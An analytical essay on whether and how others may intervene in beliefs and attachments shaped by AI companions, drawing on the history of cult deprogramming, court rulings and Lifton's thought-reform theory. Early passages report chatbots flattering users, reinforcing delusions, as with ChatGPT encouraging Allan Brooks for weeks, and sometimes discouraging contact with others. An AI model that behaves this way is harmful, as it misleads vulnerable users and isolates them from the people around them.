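# When is it legitimate to intervene on beliefs and attachments shaped by AI relationships?

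## The question and the argument for intervening

An AI relationship is a sustained exchange with a chatbot, companion or agent that the user treats as personal or relies on for guidance. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that converses in ordinary language. An agent also carries out tasks for the user, such as sending messages or making purchases. An AI companion is a system designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support.

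Some people change a good deal during a relationship with an AI system. They fall in love, take up new beliefs, let the system decide things for them or see less of their families. Relatives, doctors, companies and governments then have to ask whether they may try to reverse the change, and if so, by what means and on how much proof. Deprogramming raised the same question. Families once used it on adult children who had joined new religions, trying to make them give up the belief or group, usually while confining them against their will.

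### How common AI relationships are

Survey figures range from 4% to 33%, mostly because the surveys count different things. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". It included anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, the most common of which was amusement. Of these users, 31% considered the chatbot a friend, 20% turned to it when lonely and 9% used it for romantic chat. Those groups are roughly 8%, 5% and 2% of all adult internet users.

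The narrower figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. In the survey, 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The 4% is close to Elon's 5% for loneliness, so the two surveys' results differ less than their headlines suggest.

In the UK, occasional use of AI for companionship is much more common than regular use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 representative UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% used a system designed for companionship, so companion apps account for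 a small part of AI relationships.

The numbers are higher among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. In most of the countries, young people were more likely to give the companionship a middling rating than a high or low one. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner.

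### The changes that cause alarm

Far fewer people show signs of serious trouble. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it and about 0.07% show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. The 0.07% comes to about 490,000 people, and on the same base the 0.15% comes to about a million. These estimates don't measure how many people's difficulties were caused by ChatGPT, and Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem.

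Of these changes, outsiders tend to find love for a companion the strangest. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who were in, or had been in, romances with AI companions. Participants reported better wellbeing, milder symptoms of mental disorder and new social skills. They also said that the relationship felt like a drug they could not quit and that it left them less interested in human partners. The sample was small and recruited partly from companion forums, so it is weak evidence of how common either experience is. Still, the mixed reports are a reason not to assume that a given romance is simply good or simply bad for the person in it.

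People grieve when an AI companion changes or disappears. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) began after an online backlash against OpenAI's GPT-5 update of August 2025. It draws on 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. The researchers avoided calling the people they studied "users" because the communities felt that the word belittled their experience, so the disagreement about whether anything has gone wrong extends to the choice of terms.

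Other worries are about what people come to believe. Four of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants suggested that their companion might some day transcend the digital world, perhaps to meet them in an afterlife. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) retells a report in The Verge on "spiralism", a pattern that the AI researcher Adele Lopez found across thousands of conversations. People described contact with a mystical force tied to consciousness and AI rights, and said they had a duty to spread the word. Brinsa is a hostile commentator relying on a secondhand account, so his article is better evidence that such beliefs exist than of how many people hold them or how firmly.

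A "delusional spiral" is the usual term for a long conversation in which a chatbot and a user reinforce a false belief until the user acts on it. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes how Micky Small, 54, went to a beach in April 2025 for a sunset date with a supposed fellow writer named Aven, who never came. For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) read more than a million words of transcripts from Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month to think that the world's fate was in his hands. Brooks eventually realised what had happened and tried to report it to OpenAI. The press often calls such episodes "AI psychosis", but psychiatrists told Time that they mostly involve delusions without other symptoms of psychosis and reflect familiar vulnerabilities in a new setting.

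How far people hand decisions over to chatbots is harder to assess. In the Elon survey, 41% of companion users had consulted a chatbot on major financial questions, 39% on career or education and 31% on major family matters such as whether to have children. They may still have decided for themselves, as most people do after asking an accountant, a friend or a search engine about a pension. The worry applies to those who stop checking the answers or let an agent act unsupervised.

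As for withdrawal from people, 59% of the same group would rather talk to friends or family, 11% would rather talk to AI, and 6% said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with others. But 38% told the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest, but, as Gault notes, the survey could not show whether loneliness led them to AI or AI made them lonelier.

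Americans seem far more worried about what chatbots do to other people than about what chatbots do to them. In a Pew survey of June 2026, 39% of American adults thought that chatbots mostly hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought that they mostly help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Yet few of the adults surveyed in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) said that chatbots affected their own relationships at all. People may be judging others' chatbot use from news stories about rare cases, and users may not notice slow changes in themselves. Clinicians' reports fall somewhere in between. In a survey by the American Psychological Association (APA), 36% of psychologists said that patients were developing some dependency on a chatbot, and 15% reported distorted thinking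 or delusions in patients. Those are shares of psychologists, though, and the share of patients could be much smaller.

### What an intervention acts on

People who say that "someone should step in" may mean quite different things. They may want someone to try to change a person's beliefs, attachments, or behavior, or the product she is using.

Attachment often does not depend on belief. An attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from another and feels distress at its loss. It need not rest on any mistake. One respondent to the Elon survey said that the exchanges, like a friendship, grew deeper as one revealed more about oneself, but added that the AI did not care about the person at all. Nobody could talk this respondent out of the relationship by explaining how language models work. Lee and colleagues also found that people with AI partners hold very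 different views about whether the companion has any agency of its own.

Intervening on conduct is narrower than intervening on beliefs or attachments. A bank can delay a large transfer without changing the customer's beliefs or affections. It needs some reason to fear a loss, but not a view on whether chatbots have minds.

A company can also retrain the model, add safety limits or withdraw it. Such a change affects everyone who uses the system, including people in no trouble, and nobody has to assess them individually first. Lee and colleagues' participants found platform changes more disruptive than pressure from their social circles or public opinion, and Chen and Hiniker cite research in which people experienced a model's abrupt withdrawal as betrayal or even as a death. Changing the product therefore often means intervening on many users' attachments without asking them, though it can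 look like the gentlest option because it targets no individual.

### The six premises

Ordinarily, when an adult turns down help, that ends the matter. The argument for intervening anyway has to show why this refusal is different, and also why the proposed act would do any good. Laid out in full, it has six premises:

1. Influence: the relationship changed the user by bypassing or overpowering judgment.
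2. Ownership: the new belief, and the refusal of help, are therefore not the user's own.
3. Harm: the change does serious damage.
4. Knowledge: outsiders can tell all this reliably.
5. Remedy: the intervention restores judgment without merely substituting another influence, and someone can undo it if it proves mistaken.
6. Standing: this person or body is entitled to act.

The first premise requires much more than influence. Spouses, teachers and novels change people too, and nobody thinks this alone justifies intervening. Chatbots do tend to flatter and agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy, and 35% of companion users in the Elon survey said theirs agreed with them too much. But a person who notices the flattery is still exercising judgment about it. Flattery might also work by giving people bad reasons, which they then weigh badly, and it is far from obvious that this bypasses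 their judgment.

Even if the first premise holds, the "therefore" in the second may not be justified. People seldom reason their way into love or faith, and many later look back on how it happened and stand by it. A belief that began badly may still be the person's own now. The second half of the premise, about refusal, is riskier still. If a relative counts "I don't want your help" as a symptom of the chatbot's influence, nothing the person could say would count against the diagnosis, since agreement would also confirm it. An intervener who relies on this premise needs evidence independent of the refusal.

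Without harm there is no reason to intervene, and the family's embarrassment or disappointment is not enough to establish it. Harm also has to be judged against what the person would otherwise have, because an evening with a chatbot may replace an evening with friends or an evening alone.

The remaining premises concern the intervener more than the person in the relationship. A mother could be right that her son is deluded but have no reliable way of knowing it. She could know it but have no remedy except pressure of her own, which would leave him repeating her opinions instead of the chatbot's. Or she could have a good remedy that only a doctor or a court has the right to use. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the six premises, and treats them as independent, should also be only about 53% sure that all of them hold. The premises are not really independent, so the figure is only illustrative,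 but it is easy to feel confident about each one and overlook how much less confident one should be about all six together.

How many of the premises an intervener needs depends on the intervention. An honest conversation needs almost none. Affection is enough to entitle a friend to say "I think this is wrong, and here is why." The friend is appealing to the other person's judgment, so he or she doesn't first have to prove that it has failed. The listener can disagree or walk away, and if the friend is mistaken, the harm is little more than some irritation.

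A temporary hold on a bank transfer requires more: a real prospect of serious loss, some evidence for it, a way to lift the hold, and a legal or contractual right to impose it. It does not require a theory of how the customer came to want the transfer. Confining someone to change a belief requires all six premises. Confinement overrides the person's refusal, so that refusal must lack its usual authority. It also does grave harm if the intervener is wrong, and it puts the person under the complete control of people who want a particular answer, which is the condition for which the chatbot is criticized in the first premise.

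### Three invented cases

The following three people are invented. Each puts strain on different premises.

Ruth is a widow who calls her AI companion her husband, and she is content. Her children may find the word painful, and they may be right that the companion cannot love her. But her contentment makes the third premise harder to defend, because supporters of intervention would have to point to a loss that she does not feel. If she uses the word "husband" knowing what a language model is, there may be no false belief to correct either.

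Daniel thinks a particular chatbot is conscious, and he is spending his savings to "free" it. The harm is easy to measure from his bank statements. The belief that the chatbot is conscious is harder to deal with than it looks, because serious people disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious, and holding an unusual view on this doesn't prove that his mind is damaged. His belief that his money can free the chatbot is much easier to test. People also ruin themselves for human causes that their relatives think foolish, and this is mostly legal.

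Omar has stopped sleeping and believes that a chatbot has given him a mission. His belief resembles Brooks's, but his case is more urgent because the sleeplessness may be a sign of mania. If he is acutely ill, the illness may give others a reason to discount his refusal of treatment, whatever the chatbot did. A doctor could then justify treating him without establishing the first premise. That justification would cover only treatment of the illness, and it would end when he recovered, even if he still believed in the mission.

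## Deprogramming: what was done, who was targeted and how courts responded

From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, American families hired deprogrammers to confine their adult children and argue them out of a religion. Deprogramming is probably the closest precedent for confining someone over beliefs formed with a chatbot. The evidence is hard to use because nearly everyone who described the practice had taken a side. Deprogrammers were promoting a service, and the sociologist Anson Shupe, one of their main academic critics, testified in court for a man who was suing his deprogrammer. Court opinions are more reliable, though some recount allegations not yet proven.

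### Ted Patrick and the first cases

Ted Patrick invented deprogramming in 1971, while he was Governor Ronald Reagan's special assistant for community affairs in California. He had left school in the tenth grade and had no training in psychology. He began after a mother asked him for help with her son, who had joined the Children of God, a communal Christian group. Its members had approached Patrick's own son a week earlier. Patrick pretended to join to see how the group worked, founded a parents' organisation called FREECOG, and soon quit his job to deprogram full time. He later worked with the Citizens' Freedom Foundation, which became the Cult Awareness Network (CAN), the best-known American anti-cult organisation.

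Patrick believed that recruiters hypnotised people, partly with brain waves from their eyes and fingertips. Psychologists offered more respectable versions of the brainwashing theory, but under any version, deprogrammers could dismiss a person's objections to being seized because conversion had supposedly destroyed her ability to reason.

### Seizure, confinement and recantation

*Deprogramming Members of Religious Sects* (LeMoult, 1978) bases its account of the method largely on Patrick's own book, *Let Our Children Go!*. LeMoult was a lawyer and a severe critic of deprogramming, but Patrick had little reason to invent the details that LeMoult quotes against him.

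A deprogramming began with seizing the convert. Strong men pushed the convert into a car, and Patrick admitted using Mace, a disabling spray, on people who tried to interfere. Carol Giambalvo, who worked for CAN in the 1980s and later promoted voluntary counselling, said families more often detained people at home or in a cabin or motel room than abducted them from the street. Relatives could also supply a pretext. In *A Diagnostic that America Does Not Need*, published on a site affiliated with Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, church member Thomas Ward recalls that the car he was riding in turned into a garage in Norfolk, Virginia, and that he understood what would follow when the electric door came down behind it.

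The captors then isolated the convert, limited her sleep and told her that she could not leave until her beliefs satisfied them. Patrick told one captive that he could stay for three or four months, or longer. The first phase often took a few days, but LeMoult cites confinements of three weeks and one woman who said she had escaped after 75 days.

During this time deprogrammers and relatives came into the room to question the convert and denounce the group. Sylvia Buford, an associate of Patrick's, divided the process into five stages:

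1. The deprogrammer discredits the group's leader.
2. He points out contradictions between what the group teaches and what it does, for instance by asking how a man who exploits people can preach love.
3. The captive reaches a breaking point and begins to accept the deprogrammer's position.
4. She voices criticisms and complaints of her own.
5. She identifies with the deprogrammers and starts to think as an opponent of the group.

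No stage of deprogramming allows for a captive who hears the criticisms, weighs them and decides to stay in the group. The last stage is a change of allegiance, so it is hard to claim that the process restores judgment without replacing the group's influence with another.

The first stage could also be violent. In his book, Patrick describes his treatment of Ed Shapiro, a 20-year-old Hare Krishna devotee. Four relatives held Shapiro down while Patrick cut off the tuft of hair that devotees wear and took the beads from his neck. When Shapiro resisted, Patrick slammed him against a wall, threatened him and tore up a picture of his spiritual leader. Patrick reported that Shapiro was "out of it" within an hour.

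Recanting usually ended the interrogation, but it did not always bring freedom. The Freedom of Thought Foundation in Tucson, Arizona, took in people who had recanted, and LeMoult notes that many of them were still under court orders and could not leave. Wendy Helander, a member of the Unification Church, said that her fourteen-hour session in 1975 ended only when she signed an affidavit stating that she was willing to be forcibly removed if she ever went back to the church. Patrick could then have presented this consent, obtained under pressure, as permission to abduct her again.

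### What is known of the results

Nobody knows how many deprogrammings took place. Patrick claimed more than 1,000 by 1976 and more than 2,000 by 1980, and many other people also did them. One of them, Rabbi Maurice Davis of White Plains, New York, put his total at about 150, according to the Syracuse Herald-Journal (1980). He said most of the young people had resisted at first but eventually admitted that a cult had duped them.

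Such admissions are poor evidence of success, because a captive could often get out by making one. Jason Scott, an 18-year-old Pentecostal, pretended after several days to have changed his mind. His deprogrammer, Rick Ross, was so convinced that he proposed a celebratory dinner. Scott slipped out of the restaurant and called the police. Shapiro's supposed change of heart didn't last, and LeMoult lists his deprogramming as unsuccessful. The best-known relapse was Kathy Crampton's. She belonged to a Seattle group called the Love Family, and in 1973 Patrick and her parents took her to San Diego. Television viewers across the United States saw what looked like a successful deprogramming, but she soon escaped and went back to the group.

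Surveys of former members don't settle how effective deprogramming was. In two surveys covering 49 former members, in 1979 and 1982, 31 had left through involuntary deprogramming or a court order followed by deprogramming, and only six had left on their own. But such surveys cannot include people who faked a recantation and returned to their group, and organisations opposed to cults were much more likely to be in touch with people whom deprogrammers had brought out.

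Many converts would also have left anyway. Robbins's *Religious Movements, the State, and the Law* cites journalists who found that the Unification Church was constantly losing members, many of whom walked away because the routine had worn them out. Some studies found that more members left on their own than through deprogramming. This doesn't prove that deprogramming had no effect, since parents probably hired deprogrammers for the most committed converts, but it does mean that deprogrammers could not take credit for everyone who left.

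There is better evidence that people were hurt. Giambalvo described "horror stories" of beatings, handcuffs, weapons and rape, although she thought these happened in a minority of cases and that deprogramming had freed many people. LeMoult quotes an account by Wes Lockwood, a former member of a small Christian fellowship. During his deprogramming, Lockwood broke down in tears without knowing why, then decided to pretend that he was free of the group until he could escape. The next morning, afraid that his captors would go after another member, he put his arms through a plate-glass window and cut one so badly that he nearly lost it. He later reconciled with his captors and testified against the fellowship. A deprogrammer would count his case as a success despite the injury, and perhaps Lockwood would too.

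Saul Levine, a professor of psychiatry, worried that deprogramming could eventually leave people anxious about all their choices and dependent on other people's advice, because accepting the deprogrammer's account meant believing they had never really chosen their faith. Anti-cult groups also had practical doubts. Christianity Today's *Better Ways to Combat Cults Are Being Developed* reported that by 1982 parents, former members and even deprogrammers were renouncing coercion because it too often deepened the convert's commitment.

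### From converts to activists and lovers

Patrick started with the Children of God and eventually regarded thousands of groups as cults, all using the same techniques. His theory did little to limit which groups he counted as cults, because it concerned how people came to believe something, whatever the belief was. In practice, the main sign of brainwashing was that a relative no longer recognised the person, which can also happen after many changes that have nothing to do with religion.

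In 1979 Patrick and a mother in Washington State tried to persuade her daughter, Janet Cannefax, to divorce her husband of about seven months. The following year the parents of Susan Wirth, a 35-year-old teacher in San Francisco, paid him $27,000 because they objected to her politics. She belonged to the Coalition to Fight the Death Penalty and the African People's Solidarity Committee. Four people pushed her into a van and gagged her. By her account, they handcuffed her to a bed for two weeks, threatened her repeatedly and denied her food and water. Wirth kept her political commitments and spoke out against deprogramming, but declined to press charges against her parents or Patrick.

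In October 1981 two men seized Stephanie Riethmiller outside her apartment in Cincinnati and sprayed Mace at Patty Thiemann, the woman she lived with. Her parents had paid $8,000 to have her "deprogrammed" out of the relationship, and Patrick had referred them to the people who carried it out. Riethmiller testified that her captors held her in an Alabama cabin for seven days, where a woman harangued her about the evils of homosexuality and one of the men sexually assaulted her five nights in a row. A jury acquitted the man of the sexual charges and could not agree on the abduction charge. He served 28 days for assault, the woman received 38 days, and Patrick was acquitted.

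The relative who was paying decided who had been brainwashed, and no one had to check that judgment before the deprogrammers seized the person. These cases do not show that religious deprogrammings were insincere, and Wirth's and Riethmiller's parents may have been just as frightened as other parents.

### Fees and referrals

Patrick wrote in 1976 that he charged $1,500 on average, mostly for expenses. He testified in a 1978 lawsuit that he charged between $2,000 and $5,000, and in a 1979 interview he said $10,000. LeMoult reports an average of $9,700 for deprogrammers connected with the Tucson foundation and fees of up to $25,000 elsewhere. Guarding someone day and night takes several people and carries legal risk, so high fees don't prove bad faith. Ross reportedly charged more for Scott than for Scott's younger brothers, partly because Scott was an adult, which made prosecution more likely.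 But deprogrammers earned thousands of dollars when they found a convert to be brainwashed, which gave them little incentive to conclude otherwise.

Families often found deprogrammers through CAN, whose official policy prohibited involuntary deprogramming. Evidence in *Scott v. Ross* (1998), a Ninth Circuit appeal in Scott's lawsuit, suggests that CAN did not follow this policy strictly. An employee on its national hotline estimated that he had referred a "few hundred" people to exit counsellors, who were supposed to work without force. He also admitted giving out Ross's details perhaps six times after a television programme reported that Ross had restrained a 14-year-old. Ross had written to the director of CAN's predecessor that "a couple of cases right now would be great."

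That evidence shows that CAN made referrals, but it is less certain whether CAN took money for them. Shupe and several co-authors alleged that from the mid-1980s a unit inside CAN, called NARDEC, steered families to deprogrammers in return for cash or tax-deductible donations. They also alleged that such donations made up as much as a third of CAN's revenue. Shupe had been Scott's expert witness, and he wrote some of this work with Kendrick Moxon, the Church of Scientology lawyer who represented Scott, so the estimate needs independent support. The 1993 trial of the deprogrammer Galen Kelly provides some, because it revealed that CAN had paid him a monthly stipend, contrary to its stated policy.

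### The case for the parents

Parents had reasons to be afraid. In November 1978 more than 900 people died at Jonestown, the Guyana settlement of Jim Jones's Peoples Temple, and gunmen killed Congressman Leo Ryan, who had gone there to investigate. His daughter Patricia later became president of CAN. Rabbi Davis, who said he had known Jones, told reporters he thought the path of the cults led to Jonestown. Other fears came from personal experience. Scott's mother had belonged to his church for more than a year, and she reportedly believed that a pastor had behaved inappropriately toward one of her younger sons.

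Robbins opposed coercive deprogramming but agreed that authoritarian groups could exploit their members. He discussed allegations that the groups' businesses prospered by paying devotees little, and he thought claims of religious freedom had shielded commercial activities from proper scrutiny. He proposed regulating what the groups did without trying to change members' minds. This would have helped with wages and fraud, but much less with the distress of a mother whose son had stopped answering her letters but had broken no law and lost no money.

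Former members' gratitude is harder for critics of deprogramming to answer. LeMoult concedes that deprogrammers could produce many young people who said they had been enslaved and were now free. He gives two explanations: deprogramming brought them the family attention they had long wanted, and the pressure gave them a new identity, which they then had to defend by attacking the old one. Both may be true of some people. But in the second, he treats former members' sincere accounts of their own minds as products of pressure, which is how deprogrammers treated converts' faith. Anyone who believes a convert when she says she joined freely needs a better reason than this to disbelieve her when she later says she was rescued. Her confinement may be one, though it becomes a weaker reason the more years she goes on saying so.

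### Tolerance by police and judges

In the late 1970s, Shupe, Spielmann and Stigall's *Deprogramming* described growing sympathy among courts and legislators for detaining members of marginal religions and trying to change their beliefs. LeMoult found that police often failed to stop abductions and sometimes cooperated with them. According to Robbins, prosecutors and grand juries tended to regard the abductions as family matters. When a case reached trial, defendants could plead a "choice of evil", arguing that they had reasonably believed the convert was in greater danger from the group than from the abduction. This defence allowed extensive testimony about the group's rituals and beliefs, so jurors could acquit because they disliked the religion.

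Patrick's 1973 trial in New York went much this way. He had helped the parents of Daniel Voll, a Yale student, try to remove him from a Christian fellowship. LeMoult writes that the judge allowed the defence to probe and ridicule the group's beliefs. Christianity Today's *Ted Patrick Acquitted* reported that Voll's father admitted under cross-examination that he did not know what deprogramming might accomplish, but the court still acquitted Patrick. In Seattle the next year, Judge Walter McGovern acquitted Patrick of kidnapping Crampton and compared him to someone who runs into the street to save a child from traffic. The comparison assumes that Crampton needed rescuing, which was in dispute, since Crampton was an adult who had chosen to return to the group.

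In Queens, New York, a Hare Krishna woman accused her mother and a private detective of seizing her for four days of deprogramming. A grand jury declined to indict the mother and the detective, and instead indicted two Krishna leaders on the theory that they had imprisoned their members through "mind control". Justice John Leahy found no evidence of physical restraint or deception and dismissed the charges in 1977.

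Courts were sometimes lenient with deprogrammers, but not consistently. In *Weiss v. Patrick* (1978), a Unification Church member sued Patrick in federal district court in Rhode Island for conspiracy, assault and false imprisonment, and lost. But a California court had sentenced him to a year in prison in 1976 for holding a 19-year-old Hare Krishna convert against her will. In August 1980, one California jury cleared him in a case involving a Scientologist. The same month, he was convicted of kidnapping a waitress who had joined a small religious group, and he was sentenced to another year.

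Some parents first asked a court for a conservatorship, an order giving one person legal control over another adult's person or property. Judges sometimes granted these orders without hearing from the convert. Ward says a Pennsylvania judge who never met him declared him mentally incompetent. In Maryland, a woman sued a judge over a secret order. According to Christianity Today's *Deprogramming Cults Fight Back*, the order declared her incompetent without psychiatric testimony and authorised "lay persons" to examine and treat her. A California appeal court threw out similar orders in *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), but parents elsewhere kept seeking them.

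### The New York bills

New York came closest to authorizing deprogramming by statute. In 1980, its legislature passed a bill that would have let relatives obtain a temporary conservatorship over a cult member, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it. The sponsors rewrote the bill to meet his constitutional objections. The Christian Science Monitor's *A new move to give cult converts time to "think it over"* describes the new version, which the legislature approved on June 30, 1981.

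Under this bill, a family had to prove that a "systematic course of coercive persuasion" had impaired a person's ability to understand or control his conduct, and that the group responsible had lied about its goals and activities. If the court confirmed "psychological deterioration", it could appoint a guardian for 45 days and prescribe a programme under a psychiatrist or certified psychologist. The programme was meant to enable the person to make "informed and independent judgments", after which he would be free to go. Senator Joseph Pisani, a co-sponsor, said the bill was not designed to change anyone's mind or to judge a group's beliefs.

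On paper, the bill was a great improvement on abducting people in vans and holding them in motel rooms. A judge would decide, a professional would run the programme, and the confinement would end on a fixed date whether or not the person recanted. The New York Civil Liberties Union objected that almost any relative could apply and that the bill did not define its central terms. The second objection seems decisive to me in practice, because a judge who cannot say what coercive persuasion is will tend to infer it from how strange the belief is. The National Council of Churches, the American Jewish Congress and the state's own mental health commissioner also worried about the bill. Governor Carey vetoed it, and similar proposals failed in at least eight other states.

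### Civil rights suits in the United States

Prosecutors' reluctance mattered less once converts could sue. Helander won $5,000 from Patrick in 1976, but Ward's case was more important. According to his complaint, Ward was 28 when his parents and others kidnapped him on the way to an airport and abused him physically and psychologically while trying to change his beliefs. He sued under an 1871 civil rights law against private conspiracies to deprive people of equal protection. The trial court dismissed that claim, reasoning that his parents had acted out of concern for him and so lacked the discriminatory motive the law required.

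In *Ward v. Connor* (1981), the Fourth Circuit reversed the dismissal, holding that the law covered religious groups as well as racial ones. The judges did not question the parents' concern, but held that it did not bar the claim, because Ward had also alleged that the defendants found his beliefs intolerable and were hostile to members of his church. The ruling let the claim proceed without deciding what had happened in Norfolk, but it meant that families could no longer rely on their most natural defence, that they had acted out of love, to defeat such a claim.

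Scott's case was far more costly. His mother had left the Life Tabernacle Church, a branch of the United Pentecostal Church International, but three of her sons, including Scott, refused to leave. Shirley Landa, a volunteer contact for CAN, referred her to Ross. He first deprogrammed the two who were minors, aged 16 and 13, which was legal because they were in their mother's control. Ross and his associates then abducted Scott and held him for five days. A criminal jury acquitted Ross of unlawful imprisonment, and two of his associates pleaded guilty to coercion.

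In September 1995 a civil jury found Ross, the two associates and CAN liable for negligence and for conspiring to violate Scott's civil rights. It awarded $875,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. Ross owed $2.5 million of the punitive damages, CAN owed $1 million and each associate owed $250,000. CAN also owed 10% of the compensation, which brought its total to $1,087,500. Christianity Today reported that Scott's lawyer called this the largest civil award ever made against a deprogrammer.

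The Ninth Circuit upheld CAN's liability two to one in April 1998. The majority held that CAN members had routinely referred callers to deprogrammers, including some who used force, so Landa had followed CAN's actual practice regardless of its official policy. The dissenting judge replied that Scott's mother had reached Landa through a community hotline and had never heard of CAN at the time. The majority also remarked that CAN might have defeated the civil rights claim on other grounds it had failed to raise, which makes the decision a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests.

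When the Ninth Circuit refused in August to rehear the case, Judge Alex Kozinski and six colleagues dissented. They argued, without defending the abduction, that the judgment threatened freedom of association by destroying an advocacy group over a referral it had neither known of nor authorised. The Supreme Court rejected CAN's final appeal in March 1999 (*Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network*, The Seattle Times, 1999).

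By then CAN was bankrupt, and a Scientologist lawyer had bought its name and telephone number. Scott had reconciled with his mother and dropped his claim against Ross in return for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's work. J. Gordon Melton, a scholar of religion, said the case had virtually stopped deprogramming in the United States by cutting the lines of communication the practice relied on. The retreat from coercion had begun more than a decade earlier, so the verdict probably ended a practice already in decline.

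### Spain and Japan

In Spain, the authorities themselves took part in deprogramming. *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned six members of a group called CEIS. Police arrested them in June 1984, when most were in their early thirties. Families had complained that the group changed its followers' personalities, cut them off from relatives and incited them to prostitution to raise money. A judge ordered the six released, but told the police to hand them over to their families and to suggest psychiatric care, which was to be voluntary for adults.

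Catalan police drove them instead to a hotel about thirty kilometres from Barcelona. Each had a room with a guard always inside and planks over the window, and for three days they could not leave their rooms. They said that a psychologist and a psychiatrist tried to deprogram them at the request of an anti-sect association, Pro Juventud. They left after ten days and lodged a criminal complaint. The Spanish courts acquitted the officials, and the Supreme Court called their aim of preventing worse harm "very laudable".

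The European Court ruled unanimously that Spain had violated the right to liberty. The families and Pro Juventud had run the confinement, but it could not have happened without the police. The strongest argument for the confinement was a fear that the members might kill themselves, but the judges held that even a real risk of suicide would not have justified so major a deprivation of liberty. Each applicant received 250,000 pesetas (about €1,500), at most a hundredth of what they had requested. Because the judges had already found the detention unlawful, they thought it unnecessary to rule separately on freedom of thought and religion. They therefore left open whether the attempt to change the applicants' beliefs would have been a wrong in itself if the applicants had been free to leave.

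In Japan, families were still confining members of the Unification Church after the practice had faded in the United States. Toru Goto's relatives kept him in apartments for more than twelve years, until 2008, while trying to make him give up the church. In 2014 the Tokyo High Court ordered relatives and a deprogrammer to pay him about 22 million yen in damages, and the Supreme Court let that judgment stand in 2015.

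## Thought reform: the theory and the dispute over its science

The theory that conversion could destroy a person's ability to reason grew out of research on Communist China. "Thought reform" is the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's translation of the Chinese name for an official programme of confession and re-education. An American journalist, Edward Hunter, brought the popular word "brainwashing" into English. Psychologists and courts often preferred "coercive persuasion", meaning influence that supposedly overpowers a person's judgment. The theory is probably the best support available for the first premise of the argument for intervening, if it is right and also applies to people who are free to leave. Most of the dispute has been about whether it applies to them.

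### Lifton's interviews in Hong Kong

*Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) draws on interviews with 40 people in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. Twenty-five were Western civilians whom the Chinese authorities had imprisoned, usually on flimsy or invented charges of espionage. Only five of these were American, and thirteen were missionaries, though people sometimes describe the group as Americans or as prisoners of war. The other fifteen interviewees were Chinese intellectuals who had gone through thought reform in universities or "revolutionary colleges". Lifton typically spent 15 to 20 hours with each Westerner, often within days of release, and visited many again three or four years later.

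The Westerners had spent one to five years in detention and stood trial only shortly before their release. Jailers and cellmates combined physical force with moral pressure, demanding confessions and telling the prisoner that he could become a better man. Lifton thought this combination gave thought reform its power, and that people who saw only the brutality or only the moral appeal had misunderstood it.

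Lifton's account of a woman he calls Miss Darrow shows how the pressure could change the beliefs of someone who began by pretending. She was a missionary's daughter who had spent most of her life in China, and in prison she put on an act of being "progressive". The act made her feel dishonest, which her upbringing had taught her to dread, and she came to believe much of what she was saying to escape that feeling. She never quite believed that she had been a spy, but when she reached Hong Kong she defended her captors to reporters and decided not to mention that they had chained her. Jason Scott also pretended to his deprogrammers, but he kept his own beliefs. Pretending evidently helps only some people keep their beliefs, and Lifton explained the difference largely by how prone a person was to guilt.

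Miss Darrow's new loyalty weakened once she was home among friends who didn't share it, as usually happened. By the follow-up visits, Lifton counted only one of the 25 Westerners, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, as a lasting convert. Most of the others thought worse of Communism than they had before their arrest. They still carried fear and guilt from the experience, although many also said that surviving it had made them stronger. Even years of imprisonment under people who controlled nearly everything a prisoner saw and heard seldom produced beliefs that lasted after release. The Chinese interviews can't settle how well the programme worked on those who remained in China, because all fifteen interviewees had left, often after reacting badly to it.

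### The eight criteria

Near the end of the book, Lifton set out eight features of what he called "ideological totalism", an all-or-nothing system of belief joined to an all-or-nothing cast of mind. He offered them as criteria for judging how closely any environment resembles thought reform:

1. Milieu control: those in charge control what a person reads, hears and says, and eventually what she can admit to herself.
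2. Mystical manipulation: they arrange experiences that seem to arise spontaneously and that serve a higher purpose.
3. The demand for purity: they divide the world into pure and impure, and make people feel guilty for missing a standard nobody can meet.
4. The cult of confession: members must keep exposing their faults, including faults they do not have.
5. The "sacred science": nobody may question the central doctrine, which believers treat as both morally ultimate and scientifically exact.
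6. Loading the language: stock phrases, which Lifton called thought-terminating clichés, cut off reflection on hard questions.
7. Doctrine over person: people must reinterpret their own experience and character until these fit the doctrine.
8. The dispensing of existence: those in charge decide who has a right to exist, and outsiders can earn that right only by converting.

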